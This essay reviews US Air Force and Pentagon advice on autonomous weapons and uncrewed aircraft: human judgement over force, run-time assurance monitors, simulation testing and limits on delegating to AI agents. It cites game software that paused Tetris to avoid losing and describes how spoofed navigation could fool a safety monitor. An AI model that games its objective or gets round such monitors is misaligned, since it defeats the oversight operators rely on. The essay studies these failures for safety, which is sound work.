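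Endsley's first rule was to "automate only where necessary and at the lowest level necessary". She wanted designers to improve displays and controls first, since this might reduce workload without the cost and complexity of more autonomy. She expected most military systems to remain partly autonomous for the next 30 years. Only 11 of those years have passed, so it's too early to judge her forecast. But her advice also applies to more capable machines, because they may fail less often, which gives their operators even less practice at taking over.

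David and Nielsen thought the greater danger was moving too slowly. In the 2016 study, the Defense Science Board argued that "speed matters" both in making decisions and in getting new technology into service. Planning air operations often took several days, and software could update the plans much faster as new information arrived. David and Nielsen also recognised the out-of-the-loop problem, but looked for remedies that would work even when a person could not take control. For example, the machine could explain its actions and detect when it was outside its limits.

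The reports gave people the central decisions. People would set the limits on a machine's behaviour and the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fight. Only people could change those rules or the mission. Machines might keep learning within the limits, and a supervisor could let a machine go beyond its usual constraints to take an unexpected opportunity.

David and Nielsen predicted technological advances in the wrong order. They thought that understanding a scene, transferring skills and reasoning about general ideas might arrive in the long term, but commercial AI systems now do all three to a useful degree. David and Nielsen expected transparent decision logic and provably correct group behaviour sooner, and researchers are still struggling with both. AI systems have become more capable faster than researchers have learned to understand and check them, which makes the out-of-the-loop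 problem harder to solve.

Recent policy has favoured speed. In June 2026 President Donald Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

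### Human judgement over force

Unlike the advisers' reports, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is binding. Since 2012 it has required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes three kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon can choose targets, but a person can intervene. Other autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has activated them.

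The directive doesn't ban any of these. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to activate a weapon, and the weapon may then choose an individual target. This is less strict than Endsley's description of human decision-making about force as "a fundamental requirement", which could suggest that a person must approve every attack. David and Nielsen stressed that the policy allowed the development of lethal autonomous weapons, subject to a more rigorous review.

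Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft could not select new targets by itself if the aircraft lost communications. The directive also required controls that trained operators could readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements closely match Endsley's concern with keeping people informed.

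The January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons kept the standard of appropriate human judgement. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to help officials review proposed weapons. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

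The Air Force is working out a practical division of labour with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory reported a test in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft during air combat training. That October, Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, made its first flight, with no one on the ground steering it by stick and throttle. The general plan is for people to assign tasks and authorise the use of weapons while the aircraft fly themselves.

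On Endsley's scale, this is close to supervisory control for flying, with a lower level for weapons. It also raises the coordination problem that Murphy and Shields described, because a fighter pilot who directs two other aircraft still has to fly and fight in their own.

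## What has the Scientific Advisory Board advised, and how does it compare?

The Scientific Advisory Board has made less of its advice on autonomy public than the Defense Science Board and the Chief Scientist, who both published full reports. It published short abstracts of its 2020 study of unintended behaviour in autonomous systems and its 2022 study of responsible AI in combat, which give its recommendations but little of the reasoning. Its list of past studies refers readers to the Pentagon's technical archive, which may require registration, but neither full report appears to be public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Scientific Advisory Board to Wrap Up 2020 Studies* (2020) called the study of unintended behaviour "secretive".

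An abstract is good evidence of what a panel recommended, but the panel may have covered a subject at length in the report without mentioning it in the abstract.

### Earlier advice on uncrewed aircraft

More of the board's older work is public, and it already contains much of what Endsley wrote in 2015. The study group behind the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *UAV Technologies and Combat Operations* (1996) judged most of the technology for uncrewed aircraft mature enough for a start. But it found too little work on the people who would use them, and in particular no systematic way to divide functions between people and automation. In the board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003), another panel complained that the Air Force had done little about the software and displays for managing missions, which the 1996 group had also asked for.

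The 2003 panel supported its complaint with accident figures. Human-factors problems played a significant part in 55 of 93 mishaps of the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance drone, and in 16 of 21 for the Predator. Planning a mission for the larger Global Hawk took about 8,000 mouse clicks, and investigators blamed one crash on a programming error that made the aircraft taxi too fast. The panel traced most of the mishaps to the interface and thought better interfaces could cut losses dramatically within a year. That was optimistic, because some of the mishaps also involved training and experience.

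The panel also separated automation from autonomy 13 years before David and Nielsen did. It described automation as following a script, as in waypoint navigation, and an autonomous machine as one that could recognise a situation outside the script, plan a response and carry it out. The panel wanted research on giving people "appropriate levels of confidence" in such machines, which is close to calibrated trust. It cited several of Endsley's papers, so the resemblance to her later volume isn't surprising.

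The board returned to human-system integration, the joint design of equipment, tasks and training, in a report on weapons acquisition that Air Force Materiel Command later quoted. In February 2012, in a study of the F-22 fighter's oxygen system, the board again raised the subject and urged the Air Force to revive the field. The Air Force team that took up this recommendation started from the hypothesis that the service had no clear roles and responsibilities for the work. The board had by then been giving similar advice for 15 years, so the obstacle was probably not a lack of advice.

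### Behaviour that nobody intended

The Air Force Secretary ordered the study of unintended behaviour in a memo of 14 November 2019, according to Inside Defense. The Scientific Advisory Board released the study's terms of reference together with those for its *Air Force Communications in the Future Operating Environment* (2019). The terms for the study of unintended behaviour start from Dahm's problem of machines too adaptable to test fully, and they repeat his phrase "certifiable trust". They add that the intended behaviour may itself be imprecise, which makes it hard to say when a machine has departed from it.

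The Secretary asked the panel to study past failures, including those of airport baggage systems and self-driving cars, and trace them to the software, the surroundings or the way people used the system. The Secretary also asked it to consider enemies who tamper with a machine's data or attack its decision process directly.

In February 2020 Wojton and Porter of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, briefed the panel. Their *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2020) included the case of game-playing software that paused Tetris, which kept it from losing. The software did what its goal rewarded, and the fault lay in the goal. They also pointed out that surprising behaviour can be good, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that baffled experts and went on to win the game. The panel's own conclusions may differ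 from the briefing.

The panel made five recommendations:

- develop and test autonomous systems continuously;
- use run-time assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and intervening if it leaves its safe limits;
- build simulations from data, and include simulated attacks;
- design, validate and train teams of people and autonomous systems together;
- prepare for much larger teams of people and machines.

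### A monitor with a proven backup

Suppose an uncrewed jet must stay inside a training area but is flown by learned software that nobody can fully verify. A second, much simpler program monitors the jet's position, speed and heading. If the jet gets too close to the boundary, this program switches control from the learned software to a conventional autopilot, which turns the jet back.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the angle of bank. At 200 metres a second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. If the jet is flying straight at the boundary and the switch to the backup takes one second, the monitor must act while the jet is still nearly 2.6 kilometres away. The F-16's ground-collision system works on the same principle,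 but it monitors a pilot instead of learned software.

This avoids part of Dahm's problem. Testers cannot try every input to the learned software, but they don't need to in order to show that the jet stays in its area. They need to show that the monitor acts in time and that the backup works from any position in which it might take over. Both programs are small enough to make that realistic, provided the position data is right. False satellite-navigation signals could cause errors in the monitor as easily as in the learned software, unless the monitor has another source of position data.

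Run-time assurance works best when engineers can define the danger in advance and the backup can bring the aircraft to a safe state. Engineers can easily define a boundary on a map, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognises an attack on the wrong target, and a backup autopilot cannot help once the aircraft has released its weapon. A very cautious monitor may also interrupt the manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft from a missile.

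The Secretary seems to have expected these limits, since the terms of reference asked for methods "beyond simple run-time limiters". Wojton and Porter suggested one such method, in which engineers record a machine's internal decisions as well as its sensor readings and movements. They thought this could help a monitor detect an attack. That record might also help a monitor catch a misidentified object before the machine acts on it. The abstract is too short to show which methods the panel preferred.

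### Simulation, teams and updates

An accurate simulation can still leave out conditions that affect how a system behaves. Wojton and Porter imagined software that judges whether something is a threat partly by the angle of a gun barrel. If every barrel in the simulation points the same way, the test will miss the software's mistakes, even if the simulated sensor obeys the laws of physics perfectly. They had a similar worry about a vehicle that has to stay on the road. Testers might vary the visual contrast of the road's edge and conclude that contrast keeps the vehicle on course. But if the vehicle actually reacts to the edge's height, it could drive off a road whose edge is brightly painted but flat.

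This is a good reason to build simulations from data about how the machine makes decisions. Testers who check a simulation against live trials also need to decide how closely the two must match. One of Wojton and Porter's examples allowed a difference of ten percentage points. If the simulation predicts success in 80 per cent of trials and the machine succeeds in 13 of 20 live ones, or 65 per cent, the gap exceeds that limit. The simulation may still be accurate, because with so few trials chance alone could move the live result by about 20 points either way. Narrowing the uncertainty to five points would take about 350 live trials for just one set of conditions.

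The recommendation on teams implies that if the Air Force validates a crew and its software together, new software or a differently trained crew changes what it validated. Wojton and Porter wanted the same representative operators to work under several conditions so that testers could separate the effect of the machine from differences between people. This would help testers judge whether the results apply to other crews.

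Larger teams have many more interactions to test. Five machines form 10 pairs and 50 machines form 1,225, not counting interactions with people or within larger groups. In 2003 the board's panel warned that aircraft making decisions together would need to be certified as one system, and that no method for this existed. Wojton and Porter added that a model that predicts one soldier's behavior may fail for a squad.

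They doubted that machines would soon learn usefully while in service. They estimated that the entire planned fleet of F-35A fighters would have to fly for 200 years to gain as much experience as OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, needed to beat the world champions. The comparison reflects the learning methods of the time, and it applies only to learning from real flights. Learning in a simulator is much closer to how OpenAI Five practiced.

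For software that does change, they proposed three levels of testing, modeled on military maintenance. Deployed troops would run quick checks on critical decisions, experts would recertify particular components, and formal testing would precede fleet-wide upgrades. This would make continuous testing more practical, although a small change to a learned system can have effects that a quick check misses.

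### Limits on delegation

The 2022 panel on responsible AI assumed that AI should augment, not replace, human judgement in lethal decisions. Its four recommendations include keeping records that allow a later audit and limiting what people delegate to AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal through several steps.

A limit on delegation could be more concrete than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. For example, a commander might let an agent search an area and propose targets, but not choose one or release a weapon. The abstract has too little detail to show whether the panel had a list of such limits in mind, who would set them, or whether they would still apply when an aircraft lost contact with its commander.

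Augmenting human judgement also takes more than having a person press a button. If that person has four seconds to approve a target and no independent information about it, the machine has made most of the decision. Wojton and Porter wrote that supervision by an operator "isn't a panacea" and listed the Patriot shootings, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In each case, people were in a position to intervene.

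Audit records would help investigators see whether this had happened. They would need to include what the sensors detected, which version of the software was running, what it recommended, what the operator saw and how long the operator had to respond. Even a complete record might not explain why a neural network reached its conclusion, but it could show that the operator had no realistic chance to disagree.

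A second 2022 study, the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (2023), dealt more directly with the division of work. It compared ways of dividing functions between pilots and AI, and looked at how to test the aircraft. The public abstract omits the recommendations but gives contact details for the offices that have them.

### Later studies

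According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here's What USAF's Science Board Is Studying Now* (2023), the board looked at ways to speed up testing in 2023, including automated tests that use AI. Such tests could try far more cases than people can, but an AI tester built from similar data might share the blind spots of the system it tests. That year Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall also asked the board for a quick study of generative AI and a more permanent group on AI as a whole. In DefenseScoop's *Kendall generative AI tech like ChatGPT currently has limited military utility* (2023), Kendall said the military could not yet rely on such tools to write operation orders. Generative AI tools have improved greatly since then.

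In 2024 the board reviewed the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on uncrewed combat jets, including their autonomy. The terms of the board's *Science & Technology Review* envisaged at least 1,000 of these jets. At that scale, the issues covered by the 2020 advice on large teams become immediate. The board began its next studies in March 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). One planned subject was command and control in space (Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, *Space Domain Battle Management*, 2024). None of these later studies seems to have produced public findings on autonomy.

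### The recommendations side by side

| Scientific Advisory Board | Closest earlier advice | What the board added |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous development and testing (2020) | David and Nielsen wanted testing throughout a system's life | Little that the abstract shows |
| Run-time assurance (2020) | David and Nielsen wanted people to be able to tell when a machine was outside its limits, and Endsley wanted it to monitor itself | Intervention as well as a warning |
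| Data-driven simulation with simulated attacks (2020) | David and Nielsen recommended large-scale simulation and red teaming | More emphasis on data, though the abstract is too thin to show which data |
| Teams designed, validated and trained together (2020) | Endsley wanted airmen to train with their systems | Validation of the whole team |
| Larger mixed teams (2020) | Murphy and Shields made large teams a research priority | Unclear from the abstract |
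| Limits on delegation to AI agents (2022) | David and Nielsen wanted people to set the boundaries | A focus on lethal decisions |
| Records for later audit (2022) | David and Nielsen listed poor auditability as a barrier to trust | Records as a condition of responsible use in combat |

The Scientific Advisory Board's advice overlaps most with the Defense Science Board's on testing. Its advice on teams is closer to Endsley's volume for the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, but it gives testers a larger role. Endsley wanted training to teach airmen when to rely on a machine, and validating the team would show whether they had learned this.

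The Scientific Advisory Board panel's subject, unintended behaviour, is more distinctive than most of its remedies. The Defense Science Board had treated failures largely as obstacles to trust, while this panel had to explain the failures themselves. The Secretary chose the question, so it doesn't show that the panel's members were more cautious about autonomy.

The board also paid more attention to updating AI during operations. The small, reversible updates that David and Nielsen favoured are harder to manage in combat. An enemy might change its jamming, and developers might have a fix the next day. Sending the fix at once could introduce a new failure, but waiting a month for a full set of tests could leave crews with software that no longer works. The abstracts are too brief to show how much evidence the board would have required before releasing such a fix.
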